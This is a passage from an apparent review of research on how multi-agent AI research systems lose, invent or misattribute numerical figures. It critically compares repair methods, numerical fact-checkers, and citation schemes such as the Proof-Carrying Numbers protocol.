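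The orchestrators in these two systems hallucinated much less. The published shares, multiplied together, imply that about 10% of the sentences by AI-Q's orchestrator contained hallucinations, compared with about 56% of those by its researcher. Hirsch and colleagues think the choice of model explains the difference. AI-Q's orchestrator ran on GPT-5.2 and its researcher on Nemotron Nano 30B, a much smaller model. MS-Agent also gave its orchestrator the strongest model. TrajectoryKit used one small model, gpt-oss-20b, for every role, and most of the errors at every stage were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by swapping the models between roles.

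### Tracing errors back from the final report

Many of the notes never reach the final report, so the researchers also worked backwards from the report. For each sentence that its cited pages didn't support, they tested the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator passed, they tested the agent that had written the supporting passage, and so on until they found an error or reached a web page.

| | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
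|---|---|---|---|
| Citation recall | 58.7% | 28.5% | 7.1% |
| Errors attributed to the orchestrator | 84.7% | 52.6% | 100% |
| Errors that were hallucinations | about 31% | about 11% | 95% |

In AI-Q, the orchestrator made 200 errors and the researcher made 35, even though the researcher's error rate was more than twice as high.

The tracing rule may exaggerate the contrast, because it stops at the first agent that fails. In the Leeds example, the orchestrator passes, so the error is assigned to the researcher. If the orchestrator had also dropped the link to source B, the tracing would have stopped there, recorded an uncited output by the orchestrator, and missed the researcher's false "a year". The 84.7% may therefore overstate how many errors start with the orchestrator, and the 31% may understate how many are made up.

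In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) traced how errors led to later errors in six deep research agents, five of them commercial. They tested the agents on 100 questions chosen because they tend to provoke errors. In the Gemini and OpenAI agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to later ones occurred in the first third of the run. These early errors mostly spread from one claim to another. They seldom misdirected the research itself, since fewer than 2% of planned steps relied on an earlier hallucination.

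In one of Hirsch and colleagues' examples, an AI-Q researcher agent wrote that infrastructure made up 6–7% of the assets of large pension investors and about 9% of those of public pension reserve funds, and cited an OECD survey. The percentages came from other documents in the agent's input, and the survey didn't support them. The orchestrator repeated both figures with the same citation.

Some of MS-Agent's failures came from how it labels its notes. Its final reports sometimes cited a note's internal code instead of a web page. Such a citation is useless to a reader, but it doesn't make the content false.

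When the researchers read TrajectoryKit's faulty sentences, they repeatedly found that the orchestrator had made up a precise statistic and attached it to a real source that didn't contain it. TrajectoryKit's reports still scored about as well as MS-Agent's on a standard measure of overall quality, so the measure doesn't reveal the problem.

### What repeated summarising does to a figure

Hirsch and colleagues compare these systems to a game of telephone, in which a message changes as each player whispers it to the next. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) had found that text changed in a similar way when models repeatedly processed their own output, mainly in chains of translations.

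An agent can pass facts on intact if that is its only job. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, sent messages containing twelve made-up facts, including quantities and deadlines, through six rewrites. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived in every message format tested. Telling the model to convey every fact and keep numbers word for word raised the survival rate to 100%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, between 61% and 82% of the facts survived, depending on the format.

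Accurate copying preserves mistakes too. Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one partway through the small model's chains, and 83% to 100% of the chains still had the wrong name at the end. A wrong number would probably survive just as well, unless something else in the message contradicted it.

Research agents also have to shorten what they read, and the qualifications around a figure can be lost. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a model reduced sections of large American companies' quarterly filings to about 4% of their length. Two other models then judged whether the originals and the summaries were good or bad news for investors. Their verdicts on the original and the summary differed for 31.5% of the filings, compared with 7.0% when they read the original twice. Caveats, comparisons and similar context made up 25% of the facts in the filings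 but only 9% in the summaries. Losing "up to" and "over four years", as in the Leeds example, can make a correctly copied figure misleading.

A figure can also disappear without the model inventing a replacement. In one of the few tests of numbers alone, Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compress 2,000 measurements of how drugs act on their targets into a summary about one thirty-seventh as long. When they asked for particular values, the model gave the right one 40% of the time and answered that it didn't have the information the other 60%, so it never made up a value.

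The result was worse when the model needed the lost information for its work than when it was asked about that information directly. Zahn and Chana placed 20 project rules in a long conversation, such as a limit of 7 retries instead of the usual 3. After three rounds of summarising, only 46% of the rules remained, and the model kept working in ways that broke the missing ones. A report writer is closer to this case, because nobody asks it directly whether the notes contain a given figure.

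Small models can add details even when they have no new material to draw on. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) passed unsupported claims through chains of five agents, telling each agent to write a "verified" summary but giving it no evidence. When all five agents used the same model, unsupported additions rose from an average of 21% of the text after the first agent to 31% after the fifth. In a chain of five different models, the share rose from 6% to 59%. More than half of that increase came at the fourth agent, Mistral 7B, so one unreliable model may matter more than the number of handovers. These figures cover unsupported details of every kind, not only numbers.

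Repeated editing carries a similar risk, and both AI-Q and MS-Agent revise their reports in several rounds. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on a series of 20 edits that should have returned each document to its original state. The three best models, from early 2026, damaged about 25% of the content on average. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the best ones mostly corrupted it. About 80% of the damage came from occasional large failures, so a report can survive several edits intact and then be badly damaged by the next. The edits were demanding, such as splitting a set of accounts into separate files and merging them again, so lighter revisions would probably do less harm.

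### Passing on the evidence

Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes to AI-Q, each on its own. AI-Q's researchers normally give the orchestrator a written note with snippets from the cited pages at the end. The first change removed the note and left only the snippets, so the orchestrator worked from the system's most reliable material instead of its least reliable. The second added one sentence to the orchestrator's instructions, telling it not to use information without citations. The researchers ran each version on 50 questions:

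| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Snippets instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Instruction against uncited information | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes require few resources and neither noticeably affected quality, so they are worth trying. But the evidence that they work is weak. The recall scores have standard errors of 3 to 4 points, so a gain of 5 points could be chance. The unmodified system's score differed by nearly 6 points between the first 20 questions and the full 50. A question-by-question comparison might be clearer, but the paper doesn't report one. The gain in precision from using snippets is somewhat stronger evidence.

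The instruction also changed the kind of error the orchestrator made. Sentences with no citation fell from 48% of its errors to 13%, but all citation errors together fell only from 70% to 60%. Most of the remaining citation errors were therefore reliance on uncited input or citations that didn't cover the whole sentence. Readers may find an incomplete citation harder to notice than a missing one.

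*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) gives stronger evidence for going back to the original material, although it concerns games rather than reports. Agents had to work out the hidden rules of 56 small text-based worlds. In one version, a single agent played eight rounds and kept its full history. In another, eight agents played one round each and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. All six models tested learned less with the notes than with the full history.

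Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. When each agent could read the full record of earlier rounds before writing its note, the chain recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the worlds where the loss was largest, even though the next agent still received only 300 characters. Space wasn't the main problem, since the designers could state all of a world's rules within that limit. Telling the agents to record their evidence or keep a structured list changed little.

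Liu's agents had to discover the rules, whereas a research agent only has to copy a figure, so the size of the effect may differ for reports. But the same approach is easy to apply. An agent revising a note can start from the web pages again instead of from its previous note.

Cao and Dou tested another way to keep the evidence with the claim. Each agent received a record giving the claim's source, the evidence for it, its history and whether anything supported it. In chains of a single model, unsupported additions stayed at about 2% of the text, and more than 96% of the claims kept their meaning. The record also had a separate field for the claim, which may have encouraged the agents to copy it. The experiment can't separate the effect of that field from the effect of the added information. The original claims were unsupported, so keeping them intact is useful only if the agent that writes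 the report acts on the record's label marking them as unsupported.

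## Repairing a finished answer: deletion, quotation and rewriting compared

A system can check an answer after writing it and fix whatever the sources don't support. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared deletion, quotation and rewriting as ways to do this. Deleting the unsupported claims left the fewest faulty answers, while rewriting them kept the most text. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because rewriting lowered the share of faulty answers by 28.4, 20.9 or 1.5 percentage points depending on which model judged the results.

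Those figures cover all kinds of claims. In tests on numbers alone, the checking models caught most wrong numbers, but they missed errors more often when the number was close to the correct value, and they sometimes rejected correct numbers.

### From claim to edit

Suppose an answer says, "The Leeds office closed in March, saving $3.2 million," and the source mentions only the closure. The usual method has four steps:

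1. Split the answer into claims that each state one fact, here the closure and the saving.
2. Search the sources for passages about each claim.
3. Have a verifier, usually a language model, decide whether the source supports the claim.
4. Delete, replace or rewrite the claims that fail.

Mulakkayala and colleagues applied this method to the RAGTruth dataset, in which people have marked the unsupported phrases in models' answers. A 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, fine-tuned as a detector on other RAGTruth examples, read 2,700 answers with their sources and flagged 916 for repair. The human annotators had found errors in 740 of those 916. They had also found errors in 203 answers that the detector passed, so these were not repaired. The researchers used the best of five training runs, and a detector from a typical run would probably have flagged answers less accurately.

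A simple program then split the 916 answers into 7,926 claims. The verifier, Qwen-2.5-32B, read each claim with the source and gave a probability to "Yes" (supported) and to "No":

P(support) = P("Yes") ÷ (P("Yes") + P("No"))

Any claim that scored below 0.5 went to repair, which was 3,014 claims, or 38%. The researchers repaired every answer in three ways:

- *Deletion* removes each flagged claim.
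- *Quotation* replaces the claim with the piece of the source that shares the most words with it. If the replacement fails a check, the system deletes the claim.
- *Rewriting* asks a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-7B, to reword the claim. If the new wording fails the check, the system tries quotation and then deletion.

The check rejects a replacement that contains a number, date or name missing from the source, and then runs the verifier again. The first step is a form of digit matching, so it can let through a figure that appears in the source but refers to something else there.

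Even the rewriting version deleted more than half of the flagged claims. It reworded 913, quoted the source for 459 and deleted the other 1,642.

One summary contained the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source gave the possible sentence but not the arrest date. The three repairs produced these results:

| Repair | Text that replaced the claim |
|---|---|
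| Deletion | none |
| Quotation | "She could be sentenced to 15 years in prison." |
| Rewriting | "She could face 15 years in prison." |

Deletion removed the correct figure of 15 years along with the unsupported date, because the program had left both facts in one claim. If the program had separated them, deletion could have removed only the date.

Quotation can also fail by replacing a claim with a supported sentence about something else. In a restaurant description, the system replaced a claim about the ambiance with a sentence from the source about the overwhelming menu.

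### Three judges and three estimates

Three models then judged the original and repaired answers. An answer counted as faulty if the judge marked even one phrase in it as unsupported.

| | Original | Deletion | Quotation | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty, according to Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Faulty, according to Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Faulty, according to Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
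| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | about 75% | 80.1% |

All three judges were far too strict by the annotators' standard. Of the 176 original answers in which the annotators found no error, Qwen flagged 74.4%, Llama 78.4% and Gemma 97.7%. A judge that flags nearly every answer can't detect much improvement, which is why Gemma's estimate is so small.

The other two estimates have a different problem. Suppose a perfect repair had made all 916 answers sound, and each judge had then flagged them as often as it flagged the 176 sound originals. Qwen's flagging rate would have fallen by 19 points and Llama's by 13. Rewriting actually lowered the rates by 28 and 21 points, and deletion lowered them further, even though the verifier had missed some of the annotated errors. The judges must therefore have been responding to something besides the removal of those errors. Shorter answers contain fewer phrases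 to flag, and the repairs may also have removed errors that the annotators had missed.

The largest estimate also comes from Qwen-2.5-32B, the same model that selected the claims to repair. None of the three figures reliably measures the share of answers that rewriting fixes. The order of the methods is better supported because it was the same for all three judges, though the difference between quotation and rewriting in Llama's judgments could be due to chance.

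### Why deletion left fewer faults

Unlike deletion, rewriting can introduce new errors. The answers averaged 5.4 claims after deletion and 6.9 after rewriting, and all the extra claims were replacements for ones that the verifier had rejected.

The scoring also favours short answers, as it does on Vectara's leaderboard. If every claim had a 14% chance of being flagged, about 55% of answers with 5.4 claims would fail, and about 64% of those with 6.9. Qwen's actual failure rates were similar, at 54.4% and 65.2%. Length could therefore explain most of the gap, even if the rewritten claims were no worse than the rest.

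Deletion also does more damage when the verifier wrongly flags a claim, which happened often. Among the 6,921 claims that the researchers could match to the human annotations, the verifier flagged 86% of those with an annotated error, but only 40% of the claims it flagged had one. Deletion thus removed about three sound claims for every two unsupported ones.

As a result, the system edited 83.5% of the 176 answers in which annotators had found nothing wrong. Across all 176, deletion kept 75% of the text and rewriting kept 90%. Mulakkayala and colleagues didn't measure whether the repaired answers were complete or useful, so they don't recommend one method over the others.

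### Lost answers and new errors

*FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested a system that checks answers about company filings and rewrites unsupported claims. When the system deleted those claims instead, the share of correct answers fell from 75.1% to 70.2% on one set of questions and from 67.9% to 58.4% on another. If the unsupported claim is the figure the user asked for, deleting it leaves no answer.

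Rewriting added a new error in 4.1% of the 300 rewritten claims the researchers examined. This is hard to reconcile with their report of exactly the same rate of unsupported claims with rewriting as with deletion. Rewriting seems riskier for calculated figures. When the researchers applied an earlier method that treats all claims alike, 34% of the rewritten calculations contained new errors.

*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* tested a system that wrote answers from memory, checked them against the guidelines and revised them. Here too, corrections caused errors, introducing 17 of the 49 genuine errors that the audit found in the final answers. A single run of the checker caught only 36% to 41% of the genuine errors in the first drafts, while three runs together caught 71% to 80%. Repeating the check may therefore be worthwhile, but it will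 also produce more false alarms.

### Altered numbers that models accept

*NumPert* (Aarnes and Setty, 2025) tested verifiers on numbers alone. It started with claims that fact-checkers had rated true or false, each paired with evidence, and altered the numbers in the true claims so that those claims should now be rated false. It then asked models whether the evidence supported each claim. Aarnes and Setty repeated the test with newer models in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (2026).

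The first row of the table shows how often three models accepted the unaltered true claims, and the other rows show how often they rejected the altered ones. GPT-5.4 Pro's results come from the follow-up, which used a slightly different set of claims.

| Change to the number | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-5 | GPT-5.4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 76% | 78% |
| Wrong value in words ("3.5%" becomes "six percent") | 69% | 86% | 86% |
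| "About" a wrong value | 88% | 94% | 93% |
| Range that leaves out the true value | 82% | 92% | 93% |
| Random number of the same length | 91% | 89% | 90% |
| Minus sign added | 63% | 33% | 39% |
| Digits hidden behind # signs | 11% | 20% | 17% |

The models did worst on the last two changes, which are the least like the errors in ordinary answers. In their written reasoning, they often took the minus sign for a typo and filled in the hidden digits from the evidence. A claim with its number hidden doesn't state a wrong figure, so accepting it is a different kind of failure. GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 74% in the follow-up, but it caught about 90% on the other four changes.

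That still lets through about one wrong figure in ten. GPT-5.4 Pro also rejected 22% of the true claims, and a repair system could delete a correct number with each of those rejections.

Showing a model examples of altered claims made it stricter with both altered and unaltered claims. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 88% of the added minus signs, up from 59%, but accepted only 63% of the unaltered true claims, down from 72%. In one case, a model accepted $330,000 as close enough to the $300,000 in the evidence, but rejected it after seeing the examples.

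Fine-tuning worked much better on this test. Aarnes and Setty trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 on both altered and unaltered claims, and it caught about 98% of the altered numbers. A version trained only on unaltered claims caught fewer than 9%. That version had apparently learned to recognise claims that sounded true without comparing their numbers with the evidence.

The fine-tuned model did worse than the original Qwen3, however, on another test in which the claim stayed the same and the number in the evidence changed, as happens when someone updates a Wikipedia article. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 91% for the original. For instance, it accepted "$24.9 million" as support for a claim that a film had grossed more than $25 million, because it checked whether the two numbers were roughly equal and ignored "more than". Training on both kinds of change brought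 accuracy to 98% on both tests.

### Close values, dollar amounts and converted units

Errors close to the true value are harder to catch. Guo and colleagues' small detector caught 90% of all unsupported claims in financial answers, but only 71% of the wrong values within 5% of the correct one. It handles arithmetic separately, by choosing from 47 standard formulas, finding the inputs in the filing's tables and redoing the calculation. About half of its false alarms involved words such as "approximately", so a correctly rounded figure could trigger one.

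Models may also catch some types of false figure more easily than others. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) tested two models on false figures planted in a chain of agents. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 98% of the false percentages but only 70% of the false dollar amounts, while Llama 3 70B caught 71% and 49%. Both are older models, and the test had only 49 percentages compared with 270 dollar amounts.

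Checking every claim with a leading model is expensive, so developers often use small verifiers instead. One is MiniCheck, an open model that reads a document and a sentence and reports whether the document supports the sentence. (Vectara's HHEM does a similar job for summaries.) Zhang (2026), in *Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers*, tested several of them on 1,500 one-sentence summaries of sentences from scientific papers. Some summaries were correct. Others had errors such as these:

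- a wrong kind of unit, such as 12 mg/mL for 12 nM;
- a value wrong by a factor of ten or more, such as 9.2% for 92%;
- a smaller change in a number, such as 48 hours for 24;
- an added claim, such as "the highest ever reported".

Zhang measured how well models picked out the correct summaries using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. MiniCheck scored 0.71, the larger verifier Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B scored 0.35, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.98. Labelling every summary correct would have scored 0.36. These scores don't measure numerical skill alone, because the labelled error in more than a quarter of the summaries was an added claim.

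The paper also reports that every off-the-shelf verifier scored zero at detecting values wrong by a factor of ten or more. That result is misleading. The verifiers output only whether a claim is supported, so Zhang used rules to assign an error type to each "not supported" verdict, and those rules could never assign this type. Zhang acknowledges this in an appendix but still concludes in the main text that none of the verifiers can detect a wrong magnitude. MiniCheck may have rejected many of these summaries, but the published scores don't show how many.

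A small model that Zhang trained on these error types did well overall, with an average F1 of 0.90. But when Zhang converted correct values into equivalent units, such as 95 °C into 368.15 K, the model accepted only 36.5% of them. It usually mistook the conversion for a wrong magnitude. DeepSeek V4-Flash, a much larger model, accepted 83.4%. Adding converted values to the small model's training raised its acceptance rate to 98.2%.

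A verifier that returns only "supported" or "not supported" also gives little guidance on fixing a number. *NumTrace*, by Zhu and colleagues, gives separate verdicts on whether the digits and arithmetic match the source, whether the number refers to the right thing, and whether the cited source is authoritative and supports the claim. The figure of 256 shares, attributed to the whole Point72 group but held by one member firm, passes the first check and fails the other two. A repair system could use these verdicts to decide whether to change the number or the words around it.

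### Unsupported claims that may be true

Repair also depends on whether the system is looking for unsupported claims or false ones. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, argue that catching false claims matters more in RAG. Their method, FRANQ, estimates faithfulness first and uses it to estimate factuality:

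P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true, if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true, if unfaithful)

For long answers, FRANQ estimates three probabilities for each claim. The first comes from AlignScore, a small model that estimates how well the retrieved passages support the claim. The second is based on how likely the answering model is to produce the claim's words when given the passages, and the third on how likely it is to produce the same words without them. FRANQ then adjusts the estimates using claims that people or models have already labelled.

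Suppose the invented $3.2 million saving has a 10% chance of being faithful to the sources, a 95% chance of being true if it is faithful, and a 70% chance of being true if it isn't. FRANQ's estimate of the probability that it is true is then 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.7, or about 73%. A system that deleted only claims that were probably false would keep the figure, but one that required support from the sources would remove it.

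In tests on long answers by four small models, FRANQ's main version was better than AlignScore alone at finding false claims for all four. It had the best score of all the methods for only two, on a measure that roughly averages the share of flagged claims that were false. Its scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.17, so most of the claims it flagged were true, though the low scores probably also reflect how few false claims there were to find. The results don't separate numbers from other claims.

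Fadeeva and colleagues also tested short answers after planting errors, such as wrong dates, in half of the retrieved passages. In that test, FRANQ worked best when it used the model's memory to judge the faithful claims too. This makes sense for a search assistant that draws on unreliable web pages, but it would be a mistake for someone who wants a company's figures exactly as its report gives them, because the system could flag a correctly copied number for disagreeing with the model's memory.

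## Numbers tied to a database record: the Proof-Carrying Numbers protocol

A second model can check an answer after it is written, but its judgement is sometimes wrong. In September 2025, Solatorio of the World Bank proposed replacing that judgement with a lookup. Under the Proof-Carrying Numbers protocol (PCN), the model labels each number with the identifier of a database record, and an ordinary program compares the number with the value in that record before the reader sees the answer. A number can get a check mark only if it matches its record. But the program compares only the values, so a number with a check mark can still appear in a false sentence.

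### From record to check mark

The protocol, which deals only with numbers, has four steps:

1. The system retrieves the data for a question as records. Each record has an identifier, an indicator (such as economic growth), a place, a date, a value, a unit and notes such as the version of the dataset.
2. The model writes the answer and puts each number inside a tag that contains a record's identifier.
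3. A program outside the model looks up the identifier and compares the number with the recorded value, using rules that the data provider or the application's developer has chosen.
4. The interface shows the result. A *verified* number gets a check mark, with the record's details available on hovering. A *flagged* number has a tag but failed the comparison, so it gets a warning. A *bare* number has no tag and gets no mark.

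The model can't give a number the check mark, because the program works out each number's status from the record. If the model types its own check mark, the status doesn't change, but the symbol could fool a reader if the interface leaves it in the text.

### Four rules for a match

In the table, *v* is the number in the answer, *v\** is the value in the record, and the examples use made-up settings. A tagged number passes if it satisfies at least one active rule.

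| Rule | Condition | Example of a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | *v* = *v\** | 5.7 for 5.7 |
| Rounding to *d* decimal places | *v* and *v\** are equal after rounding both | 6 for 5.7, with *d* = 0 |
| Unit alias | *v* × *s* = *v\**, where *s* is an approved multiplier | "84 thousand" for 84,000 |
| Tolerance | *v* is within a fixed amount or a percentage of *v\**, whichever is larger, and a word such as "about" comes with it | "about 5.5" for 5.7, with limits of 0.1 and 5% |

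In the last example, 5% of 5.7 is 0.285, which is larger than 0.1. If the answer says "about", any number from 5.415 to 5.985 therefore passes, so "about 6" fails.

Solatorio's main example is a record that gives economic growth in the Philippines in 2024 as 5.7%. A tagged 5.7 passes, and a tagged 6 passes if the rules allow rounding to a whole number. An untagged 5.7 gets no verification mark, even though it is correct. Elsewhere, Solatorio calls an answer of 6% instead of 5.7% a hallucination. The rules determine whether that answer is an error, and Solatorio suggests stricter rules for drug doses than for journalism.

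The World Bank record holds the value 5.69201612823412. In Solatorio's demonstration, the model wrote 5.69%, and the program gave this correctly rounded number a warning because it was using the exact rule.

The rounding rule can also be too loose. Because it rounds both numbers, a tagged 6.4 would pass against a record of 5.7 under whole-number rounding, since both become 6. A safer rule would round only the record, to as many decimal places as the answer gives. It would accept 6 but reject 6.4, and it would also reject 6.0, which implies more precision than the rounding allows.

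The rules also don't combine. Solatorio's instructions to the model include a Philippine GDP figure of 361,751,145,451.597 dollars. Most writers would give this as "$361.8 billion", which requires changing the unit and rounding. That number would fail the exact and alias rules, and rounding to decimal places wouldn't help. It could pass only under the tolerance rule, as "about $361.8 billion".

### A matching value in a false sentence

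Solatorio proves that every verified number matches the value of some record under the rules in force. This follows directly from the design, since the program gives a check mark only when it finds such a match. But the comparison ignores the record's indicator, place and date. In this constructed example, every tag points to the Philippine growth record:

| Sentence | Tag | Status | Does the record support it? |
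|---|---|---|---|
| "The Philippine economy grew 5.7% in 2024." | yes | verified | yes |
| "Philippine prices rose 5.7% in 2024." | yes | verified | no, the record is about growth |
| "The Philippine economy grew 5.7% in 2023." | yes | verified | no, wrong year |
| "Lower interest rates raised Philippine growth to 5.7% in 2024." | yes | verified | only the growth figure |
| "The Philippine economy grew 6.2% in 2024." | yes | flagged | no |
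| "The Philippine economy grew 5.7% in 2024." | no | bare | yes |

A reader who hovers over the check mark can see the record's details and notice if the indicator or year is wrong. Solatorio warns that other readers may think the mark guarantees the whole sentence.

The demonstration contains a mild example of this problem. The model wrote that Philippine growth in 2024 "is projected to be" 5.69%, but the record doesn't describe the value as a projection. If the program had allowed rounding to two decimal places, it would have verified the number without checking whether it was a projection.

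PCN is still stricter than searching the sources for matching digits, because the number has to match one particular record. But a real figure attached to the wrong thing can pass both checks. Such figures were the most common kind of unsupported number in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample of papers by AI agents.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that addresses this gap. It finds values in the agents' files that match a number in the paper, then scores how many words the surrounding sentence or table labels share with the labels in the file. It also tries nearby false values and certifies the number only if the real value scores better than all of them. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it certified only about a quarter of the numbers in the papers.

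PCN also needs its data stored as records. That suits the World Bank, which publishes statistical databases, but someone who wants answers from an annual report must first extract the figures from its text and tables. If a model does the extraction and records revenue of $84 million as profit, an answer that gives a profit of $84 million will match the record and get a check mark. Solatorio says that PCN guarantees agreement with a chosen source, not with the truth, and in this case even the annual report doesn't support the answer.

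### Numbers without a tag

PCN's usefulness depends on how often the model tags its numbers. Solatorio writes that early experiments suggest models do so with "reasonable recall" after prompting or light fine-tuning, but gives no figures. The paper also leaves how users respond to the marks to future work. In a later World Bank blog post, *Strengthening governance and trust in AI-based data dissemination with Proof-Carrying Numbers*, Solatorio describes the marks as a way for users to see immediately whether a number matches official data, but reports no test with users. The World Bank has since released the protocol as open-source software, so outside researchers could measure both how often models tag their numbers and how users respond to the marks.

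If tags are often missing, readers will see many correct numbers without a check mark. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' program had a similar problem. Annotators traced 61 of the 95 numbers it did not certify in one sample, and 19 of 31 in another, to the right result. Those shares depend on how that program works, so PCN's could differ, but they show why a missing mark should mean "not checked" rather than "probably wrong".

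Some systems remove unverified numbers. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an automated research system that blanks any number in a table that it can't trace to a measurement. In one paper, it blanked a standard deviation of 0.0002 in the table but left the same number in the text. A bug in how the program read commas also turned the genuine value 13,365,000 into "13,---,000", and 24 values in one paper had to be restored. PCN would leave such a number readable, with a warning.

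Another option is to send unsourced numbers back for correction. *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that writes research papers from its own experiments. It first drafts notes in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to evidence, such as a line in an experiment's log. A program checks that the evidence exists and that scores match it, and the model corrects or drops claims that fail. Turning the notes into a paper can introduce new errors, so the system checks every claim again before it removes the tags.

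In Google's own tests, researchers reran the code to check each paper's main score. The scores matched in all 12 of the system's papers that they could check, compared with 42% for the least reliable of four other systems. The test covered only one score per paper, so it doesn't show how many of the other numbers had support.

### Letting software insert the number

PCN checks numbers after the model types them. In another approach, the model types only a reference, which software replaces with the value. *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes one version, called SymGen. Given data with named fields, the model writes, for example, "The visitors scored" followed by the name of the field for the visitors' points, and a program fills in the value, 30. This prevents the model from miscopying the values it references,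 but it can still choose the wrong field or type a number directly.

The researchers tested the references in summaries of 20 basketball games by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Three of them judged whether each reference pointed to the right field, and for both models more than 99.5% did. A program that instead guessed the fields by searching finished summaries for matching values was right only 35% to 46% of the time. A basketball table contains many identical small numbers, so the digits alone rarely identify the field.

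References made some tasks harder for GPT-3.5, the weaker model. On 32 questions about companies' finances, its acceptable answers fell from 30 to 21 when it had to use references without seeing any examples, while GPT-4's fell from 30 to 28. Both models are old, so current ones may well have a smaller drop.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues also tested whether seeing the references helped people find errors. Sixty participants each checked four game summaries against the statistics. In some summaries, the researchers had swapped one reference for another whose value differed by no more than 2. In two of the four, participants could hover over a number to see where it came from. This made them 20% faster and 5% more confident, but no better at finding the errors.

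PCN would mark these planted errors as verified, because each wrong number was a real value and its reference led to the field that contained it. Participants could have seen from the field's name that it was the wrong one, but having that information available didn't improve their accuracy. A check mark might make readers even less likely to look, though nobody has tested this.

### Looking up the wrong record

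*Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a looser kind of reference. Google researchers trained small models to write a plain-language question next to each statistic, such as what share of a country's energy is renewable. Software then looked up the answer in Data Commons, a Google collection of public statistics, and displayed it beside the model's own number.

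| Google's own results | 7-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics compared | 366 | 114 |
| Looked-up value correct | 57.7% | 58.8% |
| Model's own value correct | 4.9% | 16.7% |

The looked-up values were far more accurate than the model's own, but about two in five were still unsuitable. The most common cause was that the database's search returned a related statistic instead of the one requested, often because the right one was missing. These values came from official sources, so a check that compared only the digits with the database would have passed them. Only about a quarter of the models' questions produced any statistic.

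People unfamiliar with the project still preferred the answers with looked-up statistics to the original models' answers 62% of the time for the smaller model and 76% for the larger. Radhakrishnan and colleagues suspect that the raters simply liked answers with more statistics.

In a second version, software retrieved whole tables and gave them to a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, which wrote the answer. About 99% of the figures it cited agreed with the tables, but only 72% to 76% of the conclusions it drew from them were correct and supported. PCN checks only the figures. In one type of error, the model listed the top five countries but left out one that belonged there. In another, it concluded from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families. The Google team made these counts itself, on between 82 and 210 claims each, but the difference between figures and conclusions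 is too large to be chance.

### Quoting the source first

When the sources are prose, a system can have the model copy out the relevant passages before it answers. These passages serve as PCN's records, and software can check that each one appears word for word in the source.

Zhu and colleagues used this approach in *NumTrace* to test three current models. Each model quoted the lines it would use from company filings, then wrote a report with citations. For Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, about 99% of the numbers had digits and arithmetic that matched the filings, and 94% to 95% also referred to the right thing. But when a question asked for the combined holding of a group of investment firms, about 91% of the three models' numbers matched, and fewer than half referred to the right thing. The answer of 256 shares for the Point72 group was one of these errors.

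The quotations might explain the high rate of correct copying, but the researchers didn't test a version without them. Either way, quoting first didn't prevent the misattributions.

Citation interfaces show the source passage to the reader. If software copies the passage from the document, the reader can at least trust the quotation. In the Leeds example, the words "up to $3.2 million over four years" would appear beside the claimed yearly saving. The reader could see the mistake without searching the document, but would still have to compare the two figures. The basketball study suggests that showing the passage would save readers time but might not help them catch more errors.

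### Leaving calculations to code

PCN checks single values, so it can't verify a growth rate or a total unless the database already contains that figure. Solatorio proposes extending the protocol to derived numbers by having a program repeat the calculation from verified values.

There is good evidence that code improved the arithmetic of older models. Torroba Hennigen and colleagues compared three methods on 200 school maths problems and on versions of such problems with much larger numbers:

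| Method, using GPT-4 | Ordinary problems | Large numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Model works through the steps in words | 95.0% | 64.0% |
| Model writes formulas within the text, and software calculates them | 95.0% | 75.0% |
| Model writes a program, and software runs it | 95.0% | 79.5% |

The calculations made a difference only when the numbers were large. Even then, a fifth or more of the answers were wrong, because the model still had to decide what to calculate. The problems contained all the necessary figures, so the test doesn't show whether code makes the model less likely to invent a missing one.

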